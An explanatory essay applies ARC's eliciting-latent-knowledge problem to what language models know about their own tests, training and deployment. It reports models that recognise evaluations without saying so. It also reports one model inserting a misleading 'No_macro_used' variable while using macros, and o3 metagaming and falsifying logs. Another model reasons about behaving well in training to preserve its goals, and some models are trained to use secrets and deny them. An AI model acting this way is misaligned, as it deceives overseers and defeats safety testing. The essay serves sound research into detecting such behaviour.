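# Eliciting what a language model knows about its own tests, training and deployment

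## The problem of eliciting latent knowledge, and what models leave unsaid about their situation

Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is the problem of getting a trained AI system to report what it knows when people cannot check the answer. Latent knowledge is information that a network holds and can use but does not report by default. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) posed the problem in 2021 for facts about the outside world, such as whether a camera shows what is really in a room. The problem now also applies to what large language models know about themselves. A chat model may register that a conversation is a test, or that a grader will score its work, and never mention it. That information matters to anyone who uses tests to judge whether the model is safe, because a model that recognizes a test may behave better in it than it would elsewhere.

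In early 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, compared how often two Anthropic models identified interactions as evaluations when asked and how often they raised the possibility unprompted. The institute spent three working days on an early snapshot of the newer model, Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.6, which reports the company's test results, reproduces the institute's summary. When testers asked about a single interaction, Opus 4.6 identified it as an evaluation 45.5% of the time, compared with 12.5% for its predecessor, Opus 4.5. When testers didn't ask, Opus 4.6 raised the possibility in 2.3% of interactions, compared with 11.0% for Opus 4.5.

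| Model | Mentions a test unprompted | Labels a single test as a test | Picks the test out of a pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 11.4% | 15% | 62% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 11.0% | 12.5% | 72% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2.3% | 45.5% | 80% |

### What the institute measured

*UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure as the institute ran it on slightly older models. The model under test plays a research assistant inside an AI company and gets tasks that offer chances to sabotage safety research. A second model plays the user and simulates the output of every tool. To measure the unprompted rate, another model scans the transcripts, including the written reasoning where the institute has access to it, for any mention of a possible test, and people review what it flags. To measure the prompted rates, the testers either load a finished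 transcript back into the model's context and ask whether it was an evaluation, or show the model two transcripts and ask which is the evaluation. The real transcripts come from the institute's staff, who use Anthropic's coding assistant in their daily work.

The jump from 12.5% to 45.5% probably overstates how much better Opus 4.6 had become at telling tests from real work. A model that had only become more likely to answer "evaluation" would also score higher on single interactions, and the institute's summary doesn't report how often the model mistook real interactions for tests. When the model must choose which of two transcripts is the test, this bias can't raise its score, and on that task Opus 4.6 gained eight points over Opus 4.5. Still, recognition did not fall, while mentions of being tested fell by about four fifths.

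Counting mentions is also an imprecise measure. Souly and colleagues count any reference to a possible test, even a hypothetical one, and models often make one and then act as though the situation were real. OpenAI's GPT-5 had a rate of zero, but the institute had no access to its reasoning. The rates also depend heavily on the tests, and the 2.3% figure comes from one model on one set of tasks. Sonnet 4.5 mentioned testing in 26.5% of cases without reasoning and 36.3% with it in the case study, but in only 11.4% in the later round. Apollo Research, another outside tester, saw so many mentions of evaluation from early checkpoints of Opus 4.6 itself that it declined to give a formal assessment.

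The decline in mentions did not continue in later models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, published in April, reports a similar comparison by unnamed external testers. Mythos Preview mentioned the possibility of a test 12% of the time, while Opus 4.6 never did. Yet the two models were almost equally good at telling real deployment data from simulations of the same tasks, with 78% accuracy against 76%. Anthropic reported significantly more mentions from Claude Sonnet 5 than from earlier models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, published in June, describes awareness of evaluation and grading as significant and not always verbalized. A model's ability to recognize tests can therefore change separately from how often it mentions them. Between Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, recognition rose while mentions fell, and between Opus 4.6 and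 Mythos Preview, mentions rose while recognition hardly changed.

A model's recognition that it is being tested is usually called evaluation awareness. It is verbalized if the model's output mentions it and unverbalized if not. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) points out that when the verbalized rate drops, the model may be recognizing fewer tests, or it may still recognize them but no longer say so. Asking the model cannot settle which, because the question changes the input. The model may first consider that it was in a test when it is asked, so a correct answer does not show that it had recognized the test while it worked.

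Anthropic chose the second reading for Opus 4.6, which it described as "not consistently forthright about this awareness". The institute's numbers alone would not support that reading, but Anthropic also had measurements of the network's internal state, which pointed to high rates of awareness that the model did not verbalize.

What models leave unsaid matters when interpreting a test that finds no sabotage. Souly and colleagues found no sabotage by any of the four models they tested, and the institute found none by Opus 4.6. The external testers of Mythos Preview also found none in their unprompted scenarios, but they warned against relying on that result because models can probably represent these scenarios as evaluations without saying so, and it is hard to know whether they act on this.

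Making a simulation more realistic only partly prevents models from recognizing it. Souly and colleagues distinguish clues in the environment, such as an implausible tool output, from clues in the task itself. They rebuilt the environment to closely copy Anthropic's coding assistant, then ran ordinary tasks from real deployment through it. Most models did worse than chance at identifying the simulations, and the best managed 62%. The models could still recognize the simulations when given the sabotage scenarios. In their reasoning, they often cited the high stakes and the sensitivity of the work, which a tester can't remove when studying how a model behaves under high stakes.

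### Weights, activations and the assistant persona

A language model is a neural network that reads text as tokens (words or parts of words) and predicts what comes next. Training stores what the model learns in its weights, which are numbers that normally stay the same from one conversation to another. A large model has billions of them. When the model processes a particular text, it computes activations, a list of numbers for each token at each layer, or stage of processing. These activations reflect how the model interprets the current conversation.

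Developers first train the network on text by many kinds of writers, which teaches it to continue text in many voices. They then train it to speak as one character, the assistant persona, whose answers users see. The network can still write in other voices. Anthropic's researchers, for instance, had Opus 4.6 continue the user's side of a conversation instead of the assistant's. When someone asks a chat model "Is this a test?", it gives the reply that training has made likely for the assistant, which may not draw on everything the network has computed about the conversation.

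Strategic self-knowledge is information a model holds about its own situation that bears on how it should act: whether someone is testing it, who trains it and how, and where and for whom it is running. It is narrower than situational awareness, because much of what a model knows about itself has no bearing on what it should do next. According to Donnelly and colleagues, Berglund and colleagues applied the term "situational awareness" in 2023 to a model that knows it is a model and can recognize whether it is in testing or deployment.

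Where to look for these facts depends on whether they change between conversations. The name of the company that trained a model is always the same, so the weights can store it. Whether the present conversation is a test changes from prompt to prompt, so the network has to infer it each time. The second kind of fact is harder to investigate. Donnelly and colleagues note that a secret that never varies needs no label for each interaction, but a method for detecting evaluation awareness requires a label for whether the model recognized the test in each prompt, and ordinary data do not contain that information.

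Most of the measurements concern tests. On deployment, Souly and colleagues checked whether a pre-release snapshot of Opus 4.5 seemed to believe it was an assistant running inside Anthropic, the role they had given it. It rarely challenged the role outright, but it expressed more doubt on safety-relevant tasks and was generally more suspicious when the research would change the model itself. On training, Anthropic describes an episode in which Mythos Preview was told to avoid macros, used them anyway, and put a variable named "No_macro_used" at the top of its script. Translations of its activations referred to a grader, which its written output did not mention. Anthropic did not test whether the content found in the activations had caused the behaviour.

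### The SmartVault and its two reporters

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) set out the general form of the problem before chat assistants were in wide use. Its example is the SmartVault, an imaginary building full of sensors and machinery that guards a diamond. The owner can watch the room through a camera but cannot operate the machinery, so an AI does that. The AI is built around a predictor, which takes the footage so far and a candidate sequence of actions, and outputs the footage the camera would record next if those actions were taken. People rate predicted footage by how good the outcome looks, a second model learns to imitate their ratings, and the AI searches for actions whose predicted footage that model rates highly.

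People can follow some simple plans, but others are so complicated that people can judge them only by the final camera image. A plan that swaps the diamond for a fake, or makes the camera show a false image, can produce the same final image as a plan that stops the thief, so a search for good-looking footage would not favor either one. Christiano and colleagues grant that extra cameras would be sensible, but they doubt that cameras would be enough against sufficiently sophisticated plans. They also dislike the idea that owners would have to keep installing sensors to protect the diamond from their own security system.

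The predictor does contain the missing information, though. To forecast correctly what a tampered camera will show, it must have taken the tampering into account somewhere in its computation. A truthful "no" to the question "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" is enough for the owner to reject the plan, even without understanding the trick.

Christiano and colleagues therefore add a reporter, a second output attached to the predictor. It shares all the computation the predictor uses to work out what is happening, and uses it to answer questions in words. Training the reporter requires questions with known answers, which people can supply only when they can tell what happened. The obvious approach is to let a weak AI run the vault, so that any tampering is clumsy and visible, and have people label those cases. The hope is that a reporter trained on them also answers honestly in the hard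 cases. This might work because the predictor already represents the situation, and putting that representation into words might be the most natural way to answer.

To show how the approach could fail, the report supposes a simple case in which the predictor and people both reason with Bayes nets, which are webs of variables with arrows marking what depends on what. The predictor fixes the variables it can observe and infers probabilities for the others. Its variables differ from those people use. It might track what occupies each point in space, while a person thinks in terms such as "inside the vault", "in a robber's pack" or "out of the country".

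Two quite different reporters are possible. The direct translator converts the predictor's variables into the person's. It finds the coordinates of the diamond, checks which of the person's categories covers them, and answers accordingly. The human simulator works out what a person who saw the footage and the actions would believe and gives that as its answer, using almost none of the predictor's conclusions.

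Let *z* stand for what the predictor has worked out and *o* for what a person can observe: the first stretch of video, the actions and the predicted video. The direct translator answers from *z*, and the human simulator answers from *o*. The training set contains only cases in which people reach the right conclusion from *o*, so the two reporters give the same answers and earn the same loss, the error score that training reduces. They differ only where *o* misleads people and *z* does not, which are the cases the owner wanted a reporter for. Mistakes in the labels favour the human simulator, because it reproduces them and earns a low loss, while the direct translator is penalised for answering correctly.

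### Builder, breaker and the worst case

ARC works on the problem through a game between a builder and a breaker. The builder proposes a training strategy, and the breaker describes a situation in which it might fail. The builder then says which reporter training should produce in that situation, and the breaker describes a bad reporter that it could produce instead. The strategy is rejected unless the builder can show that the breaker's story is inconsistent or implausible. The breaker's counterexample counts only if it is clear that the model understands the question, answers it wrongly, and knows the answer is wrong.

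Much of the report consists of rounds of this game, and the early rounds try to obtain better labels. Suppose a trusted person operates the vault, tries to fool the people watching, and then labels the footage. People might be able to think of a hundred software flaws in the camera. The operator exploits number 9, while an observer checks numbers 12, 17 and 90 and sees nothing wrong, so a reporter that copies the observer gets the label wrong. The breaker answers with a reporter that simulates a more careful person, one who checks all hundred. This reporter does as well as the direct translator on the training data, but fails once the AI exploits something that no person has thought of.

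The builder can then bring in AI assistants to extend what people understand. But some kinds of knowledge may take less computation to acquire by training a network to predict well than by anything resembling science. ARC wants a solution that uses only a little more computation than the unaligned system, and within that limit people's understanding may never catch up with the network's. As a last resort, the builder can have people adopt whatever model of the world predicts best, but the breaker replies that this model may contain nothing that corresponds to a diamond. In its announcement of the report, ARC described learning to map between an AI's model of the world and a human's as the core difficulty. Later rounds keep the labels as they are and constrain the reporter.

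A defeat in this game shows only that training could yield a human simulator. Christiano and colleagues concede that it is "not obvious" which of the two reporters gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts the weights, would find. They set such a strict standard because they fear that a method that works on systems of about human ability may fail soon afterwards, with little warning and no time to replace it. They also expect to make faster progress on simple imagined cases than on messy real ones. They answer the objection that no real network is a tidy Bayes net by saying that it would be odd for a method to work on a messy predictor and fail on a clean one.

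For someone auditing an existing model, a method that beats guesswork on today's networks is useful even if a breaker can imagine a network that defeats it. But the auditor still faces the problem with the training set, because honest answers where people can check are not enough to show that the model answers honestly where they can't.

In a chat model, the network processing the conversation corresponds to the predictor, and the assistant persona answering a question corresponds to the reporter. Christiano and colleagues considered only concrete facts about the outside world, not what an AI is trying to do or whether it is lying. The facts that Opus 4.6 left unmentioned are about the model's own situation. Which ways of eliciting latent knowledge work for facts like these?

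## How the problem changes when the hidden fact concerns the model itself

When the network is the predictor, the reporter can be the assistant persona or a reader added by an auditor. An added reader is a second model or a simple formula that takes the network's activations as input and produces its own answer.

### The persona simulator

Chat training is likely to produce another bad reporter besides ARC's human simulator, one that gives whatever answer people would expect from the trained assistant. It could be called the persona simulator, though that is not an established name.

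A human simulator and a persona simulator can disagree. Suppose a conversation contains an obvious sign that it is a test, such as a bank whose customers are all called John Doe. A human simulator would say it is a test, because any reader would think so, but a persona simulator would say it is real if training rewarded the assistant for treating every request as genuine. In a subtle test, the human simulator would say the conversation is real, while a persona simulator whose training rewarded caution might say it could be a test. It would say this regardless of what the network had detected, so a persona simulator's answer that a conversation may be a test is no more informative than its answer that the conversation is real.

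Some evidence suggests that chat models answer questions in character. *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* (2026) argues that if a model has a "self" at all, it is the Assistant, the character that the later stages of training mainly shape. It cites work which found that the main direction along which personas differ in chat models' activations is an "Assistant Axis". If so, a question addressed to "you" is largely a question to that character.

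A network may keep a separate record of a fact even when the character it plays contradicts it. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) measured how strongly activations marked statements as true, and how this changed when the model took on a persona such as a historical figure. The answers followed the persona, but the internal representations of fact mostly changed little. Deeper character training began to shift those representations too, most clearly in the larger model. Training the assistant is also a form of character training, so it could in principle overwrite the record that an auditor hopes to find. However, the study tested statements about the outside world, not about the model's own situation.

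*Strangers to Themselves* (2026) compared models' descriptions of their own behaviour with measurements of that behaviour. A model's self-description fit other models about as well as it fit the model itself, a result described in the paper as "a generic prior in first-person clothing". Some of the mismatch between description and behaviour arose because models withheld information, but removing the pressure to withhold it did not restore self-knowledge. A persona simulator would also produce generic self-descriptions, since assistants from different companies resemble one another. However, the study did not cover evaluation awareness, and answers about the present conversation may be less generic than answers about habits. Opus 4.6 picked the test out of a pair 80% of the time, which it could not have done with a stock reply.

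### Which facts about itself a model could report

ARC's limit to concrete facts about the outside world reflects an interest in causal history. Christiano and colleagues want to know whether a scene looks normal because it is normal, or because someone deliberately made it look that way. In one of their examples, people who seem happy turn out to be actors.

A test of a chat model has the same kind of setup. A request for help with a failing server may come from a real engineer or from a script imitating one, and the wording can be identical. Whether an engineer or a script sent it is a fact about the world that doesn't depend on any theory of machine minds. The same is true of whether a tool's output came from a real computer, whether a program will score the reply, and which company trained the model. Much strategic self-knowledge therefore falls within ARC's limit, even though it is about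 the model.

The questions "Are you trying to pass?" and "Would you act differently if nobody were watching?" do not meet this requirement. Less obviously, neither does "Do you believe this is a test?", because it is about the model's state of mind. Although the auditor wants to know what the model believes, it is better to ask "Is this a test?" A direct translator would answer from what the network has concluded, so its answer would reveal the belief without having to describe it.

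ARC also set aside borderline cases, but there are many when the hidden fact concerns the model itself. In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026), OpenAI researchers Bronson Schoen and Jenny Nitishinskaya describe how the line between training, evaluation and deployment is blurring. Developers monitor real use, build evaluations from real transcripts, and may train later models on what happens in deployment. If a company replays a customer's old request to a new model and scores the result, "Is this real?" has no clear answer. To catch a reporter in a clear error, an auditor has to choose cases where the answer doesn't depend on how the terms are defined.

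Translation, though, should be easier than in the SmartVault, where the reporter might have to turn an alien description of physics into a sentence about a diamond. A test is already a human concept, and language models learn from text in which people discuss tests. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that in every model it examined, a linear rule could separate tests from other conversations using the activations at some layers. The models' outputs only partly expressed this distinction.

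The problem is easier in this case, but it is not trivial. When the OpenAI researchers studied o3, a reasoning model from the company, they found that it had come to use "watchers", "scoreboard" and "aggregator" in its written reasoning for whoever or whatever might be judging it. They needed extensive manual review to spot these words. They also tried steering, which means adding a direction to the model's activations to see whether its behaviour changes. They used a direction meant to separate "evaluation" from "deployment", but the results were mixed, and in some evaluations steering either way removed the misaligned actions. Schoen and Nitishinskaya concluded that this contrast was not the right concept for o3. The model's own concept may be closer to "something here will score me", which also applies to much of training and deployment.

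### Truth labels and belief labels

In the SmartVault example, people lack the right answers for the hard cases. But a developer who writes a test knows that it is a test, and can produce thousands of correctly labelled examples. These are truth labels, which record whether a statement is true, rather than belief labels, which would record whether the model believes it.

The same distinction matters when building lie detectors. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) argues that such a detector should respond when a model asserts the opposite of what it believes, but not when it asserts a falsehood it believes. A chat model that calls a test a real conversation may be concealing that it noticed the test, or it may be mistaken, and truth labels mark the answer as wrong in both cases.

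This example is based on ARC's setup, but the numbers are invented and it is not a published result. An auditor runs 100 subtle tests, and the network registers 60 of them as tests. A reporter that acts as a direct translator reports those 60 as tests and the other 40 as real conversations. If the reporter is trained on truth labels, training penalises it for those 40 answers, even though all 100 match what the network registered.

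The example also needs real conversations, because otherwise a reporter could win by always answering "test". Suppose there are 100 of them, and the network mistakes 10 for tests. The direct translator repeats those mistakes and receives 10 more penalties. Another reporter ignores what the network registered and rereads the conversation with the question in mind to work out whether it is a test. In this example, it identifies the 60 tests that the network registered and 25 that the network missed, and it repeats only 5 of the network's 10 false alarms. The last reporter in the comparison is a persona simulator that always denies being tested.

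| Reporter | Errors against truth labels | Errors against belief labels |
|---|---|---|
| Direct translator | 50 | 0 |
| Reporter that works it out afresh | 20 | 30 |
| Persona simulator that always says "real" | 100 | 70 |

Training on truth labels helps by steering away from this persona simulator, but it favours the reporter that works out the answer afresh, which would mislead the auditor. On 25 tests, that reporter would report that the network had recognised the test when it had not, and the auditor might then discount good behaviour that was not a response to being tested.

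Something similar happens in the SmartVault. Christiano and colleagues note that when a human operator's trick also fools the AI, the direct translator gets "dinged" for an honest mistake. The rival reporter fails on the same cases, so the two do equally well. In the chat model, however, the rival can do better than the direct translator, because it looks a second time and can find clues that the network missed at first.

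ARC's suggestions for coping with bad labels do not help much either. Christiano and colleagues propose penalising only answers that people are confident are wrong, and rechecking or discarding the few examples that have a suspiciously large effect on training. Both ideas are meant for mistaken labels, but here the labels are correct and the developer is rightly confident in them. The auditor could drop the subtle tests and keep only obvious ones, along with real conversations that nobody would mistake for tests, so that truth and belief labels agree. But then both reporters would have the same loss, so the data would not favour the direct translator.

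*Did you lie?* (2026), a study of lie detectors, points out that collecting belief labels is circular, because proving that a model believes the opposite of what it says is itself a kind of lie detection. It suggests relying on cases where we can be confident that the model holds the belief, for instance because it shows the same belief in several harmless contexts. This works for a fact such as the capital of France, but it works badly for "this conversation is a test", which is a fact about one conversation and can't come up in others.

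*Telling FIBS* (2026), a paper on detecting sabotage, gives a working definition of belief, writing Bel*_M_*(*s* | *C*) for "model *M* believes statement *s* in context *C*". A model counts as believing *s* if, among other possible grounds, it achieves low loss on training text that it could not predict well without having internalised *s* as true. Researchers can deliberately meet this condition by training a fact into a model, and models built to supply belief labels are based on this idea. This condition, too, suits lasting facts better than passing ones.

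Ordinary models allow only indirect measures of whether they know they are being tested. At Anthropic, an investigator uses interpretability tools to examine audit transcripts, and a judge scores from 1 to 10 how far the model internally treats the situation as a test. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43% of transcripts from Claude Mythos 5.2 scored 6 or higher, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5. A score of 6 requires that awareness of the test shape a concrete choice, while scores of 2 to 5 cover both weak evidence and awareness unconnected to anything the model does. The 43% therefore leaves out transcripts in which the model noticed the test and carried on as normal. Using such scores to grade another elicitation method would also mean checking one way of reading activations against another.

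### Asking and training can change the answer

Asking whether the diamond is still in the vault doesn't affect whether it is there. In ARC's formal statement of the problem, the system receives a question only after it has produced all its other outputs, so the question cannot affect them. With a chat model, the question becomes part of the input and can prompt the model to recognize the fact it is being asked about.

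A small experiment in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) shows how much a single mention of a test can matter. On a task designed to tempt models into a forbidden shortcut, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 took the shortcut in 34% of runs. The rate fell to 7% when the prompt began with a line stating that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour. The same line made little difference for Fable 5.1, which took the shortcut in 57% of runs without it and 53% with it. The author calls the work very tentative, and the experiment tested the effect of a statement rather than a question. Still, Fable 5.2 would have had less to learn from the line if it had already taken the task for a behavioural test in most runs.

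An added reader can avoid this problem by using only activations from before the question. In most chat models, the activations at each token depend only on that token and the ones before it, so a later question does not change earlier activations. The reader still has to be trained, however, and the shortage of belief labels is just as much a problem for that training.

Training raises another difficulty that the SmartVault lacks. A developer who trains a model to answer honestly about its situation has to use exercises, which the model may recognise as such. It could then learn to be honest only where a grader is likely to know the answer. Schoen and Nitishinskaya call reasoning about scoring or oversight that lies outside a scenario's own story "metagaming". During a stretch of o3's reinforcement learning, which rewards outputs that score well, the share of alignment tests in which the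 model's reasoning mentioned that it might be in such a test rose from 2% to 20.6%, although none of the training tasks in that stretch concerned alignment.

Later alignment training did not reliably remove such reasoning. In an impossible coding task that tempted the model to claim success, metagaming fell only from 62.1% to 58.3%. In a task that tempted the model to falsify a log, metagaming fell from 54.9% to 2.7%, and misaligned actions fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. OpenAI could not yet tell whether the model had begun to act well for the intended reasons or had learned to leave its metagaming unsaid, and honesty training could leave a developer with the same doubt.

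The correct labels also become less clear. Suppose the developer wants examples in which "No, this is not a test" is the right answer, and takes them from real customer conversations. Once the developer replays a conversation as a training example with a grader attached, it is no longer live. "No" is then correct about where the transcript came from but arguably false about the present moment. A model that notices the difference would be learning to give an answer it has reason to think is untrue.

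### What labels exist for which facts

Whether the present conversation is a test is the fact with the best truth labels and some of the worst belief labels.

Facts about how tests are designed are easier. *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale* (2026) sorts the clues that models cite when they suspect a test. Some are features of the format, such as multiple-choice options or stiffly formal questions. Others are memories of known benchmarks, such as GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. A model may also infer from the context that someone is testing a particular ability. What a model remembers about benchmarks doesn't change between conversations, so an auditor can ask about it in many harmless settings and compare the answers with the published test. This gives the auditor truth labels and a fair approximation of belief labels.

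A model that knows how tests are designed may not have applied that knowledge in a given conversation, and it can get the details wrong. OpenAI cites METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, which observed that GPT-5 sometimes correctly inferred that it was being evaluated but attributed the evaluation to the wrong organisation. OpenAI also found that in the reasoning it studied, "Redwood", from the research group Redwood Research, referred to almost anything to do with AI safety or evaluation. A direct translator would report such mistakes, and labels for who actually runs a test would penalise it for doing so.

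The developer knows how it trained the model and whether a given output will feed into an update, but an outside auditor often knows neither. There is little evidence of what models believe about these facts, and some of the most direct comes from Apollo Research. While reviewing transcripts of standard evaluations for *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior*, Højmark and Newman (2026) noticed that GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, occasionally reasoned about how its actions would shape later models. It considered that training might reinforce a misaligned action and make similar ones more likely, and it weighed what kind of agent it wanted to be in future. Nothing in those environments mentioned training or future models, and nobody had tried to elicit the reasoning.

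These transcripts are useful partly because the model's belief was apparently wrong. It thought it was in training, while Apollo was running evaluations. The correct truth label would be "not training", but a direct translator would report the model's belief, "training". Truth labels would therefore penalize the honest report, which is the 60-of-100 problem in the other direction. This is visible only because GLM-5.3 wrote out its reasoning. Otherwise, an outside auditor would have seen the model behaving well with no sign of why.

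GLM-5.3 appeared to be protecting goals that it thought its developer wanted. Højmark and Newman worry that a model with bad goals could reason the same way, behave well during training so that its goals survive, and pursue them afterwards. Their best guess is that the reasoning grew out of elaborate metagaming and reward-seeking during reinforcement learning. They want researchers to look for such reasoning throughout training, not only in the finished model, and urge developers who find it to disclose it. Looking during training also helps auditors, because the developer can record exactly which outputs led to which updates.

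For deployment, the company's logs provide truth labels, but there are hardly any labels for what the model believes. OpenAI searched samples of its own traffic for metagaming. Manual review confirmed it in about 0.01% of internal conversations with Codex, the company's coding agent, and in about 0.03% of the assistant's turns in ChatGPT. None of the confirmed samples showed awareness of the deployment environment. Either the models rarely work out where they are running or they rarely write it down, and counting cases in their written reasoning can't show which. Some truth labels also can't be assigned at the time of the conversation. For example, whether a conversation will help train a future model may depend on a decision the company hasn't yet made.

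### The case that this is not an ELK problem

One could object that ELK is the wrong frame for all of this. The SmartVault's predictor has to represent tampering to do its job, but a chat model can fix a bug or answer a question without representing that it is in a test. Christiano and colleagues list several informal signs that a model knows something. One is that a feature of its computation tracks the fact and the model achieves a lower loss as a result. That sign may be absent in many tests.

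A model that seems to recognize a test may only be detecting the test's format. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (2026) examined linear probes, simple detectors that score how strongly activations express a concept. It concluded that a probe for evaluation awareness may be responding to the layout of benchmark questions, because benchmarks and ordinary requests usually differ in layout as well as in purpose. The same doubt applies to the finding that a linear rule can separate tests from other conversations in every model examined. A network can register "multiple-choice question" without believing that someone is testing it, in which case a reporter would have no such belief to translate.

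The model may also have no single belief about its situation. Schoen and Nitishinskaya write that by the end of the training they studied, they had difficulty telling whether the model thought it was in an alignment evaluation or in training. Its reasoning used the two terms loosely and sometimes went back and forth between them. In one task, they told the model it was in an evaluation. Measures of "eval awareness" still rose over training when a high score would block the model's deployment, but not when a low score would. The model had the same information about being tested in both versions, so the measures must have reflected something besides recognition of the test, probably how much the test's consequences mattered to the model's choice.

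These objections weaken particular pieces of evidence, but they don't dispose of the problem. The study of layout used only linear probes on one model with 8 billion parameters, and it leaves open whether other kinds of representation exist. *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale* reports that evaluation awareness depends less on format and more on context in larger models, which makes layout a weaker explanation for them. Layout also doesn't easily explain why models in the UK AI Security Institute's case study recognised the sabotage scenarios but mostly not the ordinary tasks in the same simulated environment.

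Unlike ordinary text prediction, reinforcement learning can train a model to use facts about how it is scored. When a program scores the output, the score depends on what the program checks for, so facts about who is scoring and how are useful to the network, much as facts about the camera are useful to the SmartVault's predictor. During this kind of training, o3's reasoning about reward increased.

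Information counts as latent knowledge only if the network can use it, which excludes a trace of layout that affects nothing. The network's internal record that it is in a test qualifies if changing that record changes what the model does. The auditor therefore has to establish that the information affects behaviour before treating the persona's silence as a failure to report. This has to be checked separately for each fact and each model, because a model might have latent knowledge that a grader is present but none about where it is deployed.

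The last form of the objection, that people can check the model's answer, holds only for whether something is a test, which the developer already knows. Neither the developer nor anyone else outside the network can look up whether the model recognised the test and took it into account.

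## Questioning the model outside its assistant role

An auditor who can't see a model's activations can still change the question or the character that answers it. This is the easiest way to look for latent knowledge, since it takes little more than sending the model text and sampling its continuation.

### Three ways to ask about a test

An auditor can ask the assistant directly whether it is in a test, but asking before or during the task may change the behaviour under study, as a single line about a benchmark did with Fable 5.2. Asking after the task avoids this because the model has already acted, but the model can then draw on the whole transcript, including clues that appeared after its important decisions. An auditor can also ask an open question about what the user was trying to achieve, without referring to tests, and have a second model check whether the answer mentions them.

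Most of the available numbers come from asking models closed questions about finished transcripts. Needham and colleagues set the pattern in their 2025 paper *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*. According to *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026), Needham's team gathered 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources, covering both evaluations and real use, and had nine advanced models classify them. The team chose five questions from a pool of 28, based on cost and how well GPT-4.1 did with them, and asked every model the same five.

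The results are in AUROC, the chance that a detector scores a random test above a random real conversation. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1. Scores in Needham and colleagues' study reached 0.83 overall and 0.95 on agentic transcripts, where a model works through a task with tools. When Li and colleagues repeated the exercise with 746 newer transcripts and 12 models, scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, with Claude Opus 4.6 scoring highest.

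A high AUROC doesn't mean an auditor can trust the answer about a single conversation. Suppose a model answers "evaluation" to all five questions about every test, and to four of the five about every real conversation. Ranking conversations by their number of "evaluation" answers puts every test above every real conversation, so the AUROC is 1. But a majority vote over the five answers would label every real conversation a test.

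Direct questions do seem to push models toward answering "evaluation". In one experiment, Li and colleagues had six models judge real coding sessions, some their own and some by other models, and about half of the answers were "evaluation". The rate also varied with the model that produced the session, from 41% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 60% for Google's Gemini. Li and colleagues chose AUROC because a bias that raises all scores equally doesn't affect it, but they concede that the bias may be larger for ambiguous real conversations, which would distort AUROC too. The UK AI Security Institute's follow-up questions had a related weakness, since models labelled real coding sessions as tests about as often as they did simulated copies of those sessions.

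The wording of a question can affect a model's answer more than the transcript does. On two benchmarks of realistic work, GPT-5.4 answered "evaluation" 0% to 5% of the time when asked about the motivation behind the interaction, but more than 89% of the time when asked about the interaction's origin, on the same transcripts. Both answers can be reasonable, because a benchmark can consist of practical tasks. But an auditor who had asked only about motivation would have concluded that GPT-5.4 did not recognize the evaluations.

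Questions that work on one model may also fail on another. For each of six models, Li and colleagues tested every combination of up to five questions from a pool of 20 and kept the best. No question was in all six sets. The most common one was in five, but it did no better than chance on GPT-5.4. Using one fixed set for every model lowered AUROC by as much as 0.08, more than half the gap between the best and worst of the 12 models.

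There is less evidence on open questions. Three of the 20 questions avoid the word "evaluation", but they are still closed questions. One of them, which asks whether the exchange arose naturally, was in the best set for four of the six models. An open question about the user's purpose avoids introducing the idea of a test, but it is less sensitive, because a model that suspects a test may just describe the task. Being asked to guess a user's motives is also odd enough to arouse suspicion. It makes sense to ask the open question and the direct one in separate copies of the same conversation, so that neither affects the answer to the other.

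All three formats rely on the assistant answering honestly. Li and colleagues call this an open problem and say that neither they nor earlier researchers have tested whether it does.

### Models trained to use a fact and deny it

Researchers can study dishonest answers by training a model to give them. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) built three families of model organisms, which are models trained to have a property so that researchers can test methods for finding it. Each model uses a fact in its work but, when a user asks, denies knowing it or refuses to reveal it.

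One family of models was trained to treat the user as a woman in one version and as a man in the other. The training data for each version included 500 first-person questions on subjects such as health and clothing, with answers that always suited that gender. When a user asks how much iron they need each day, the female version recommends 18 mg and the male version 8 mg. Another 150 examples taught the models to say, when asked, that they couldn't determine the user's gender.

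Another family plays a guessing game, giving hints about a secret word such as "gold" without saying it. The last family receives a prompt containing an instruction, such as to reply in Polish or in the style of a telegram, written in Base64, a standard way of encoding data as plain characters. The model follows the instruction but won't reveal it. On tasks that required the hidden fact, all three families did about as well as ordinary models whose prompts stated the fact outright, so the training had worked.

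The auditor was a language model, always smaller than the model it examined, and was told what kind of secret to look for. In each trial it received one question, one reply and the output of one technique. It had one guess at the word or the gender, and random guessing would get the gender right half the time. It had five guesses at the encoded instruction. GPT-4 rated how close each one came to the real instruction, and only the best rating counted.

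In two of the techniques, the researchers write an opening and the model continues from it. In the first, the opening begins the assistant's answer, as though the assistant had already agreed to reveal the secret. In the second, the opening begins the user's next message, so the model writes as the user. The scores below are for prompts that directly demanded the secret.

| What the auditor saw besides the question | Secret word | Encoded instruction | User's gender |
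|---|---|---|---|
| The assistant's reply only | 1.1 | 13.4 | 50.5 |
| An answer begun for the assistant | 4.3 | 95.9 | 95.5 |
| A message written from the user's side | 7.2 | 96.8 | 97.7 |
| The best internal method for that secret | 4.1 | 52.2 | 87.0 |
| A reply with noise added to the activations | 1.4 | 16.8 | 57.1 |
| A reply after many examples of assistants revealing secrets | 1.5 | 18.0 | 56.1 |

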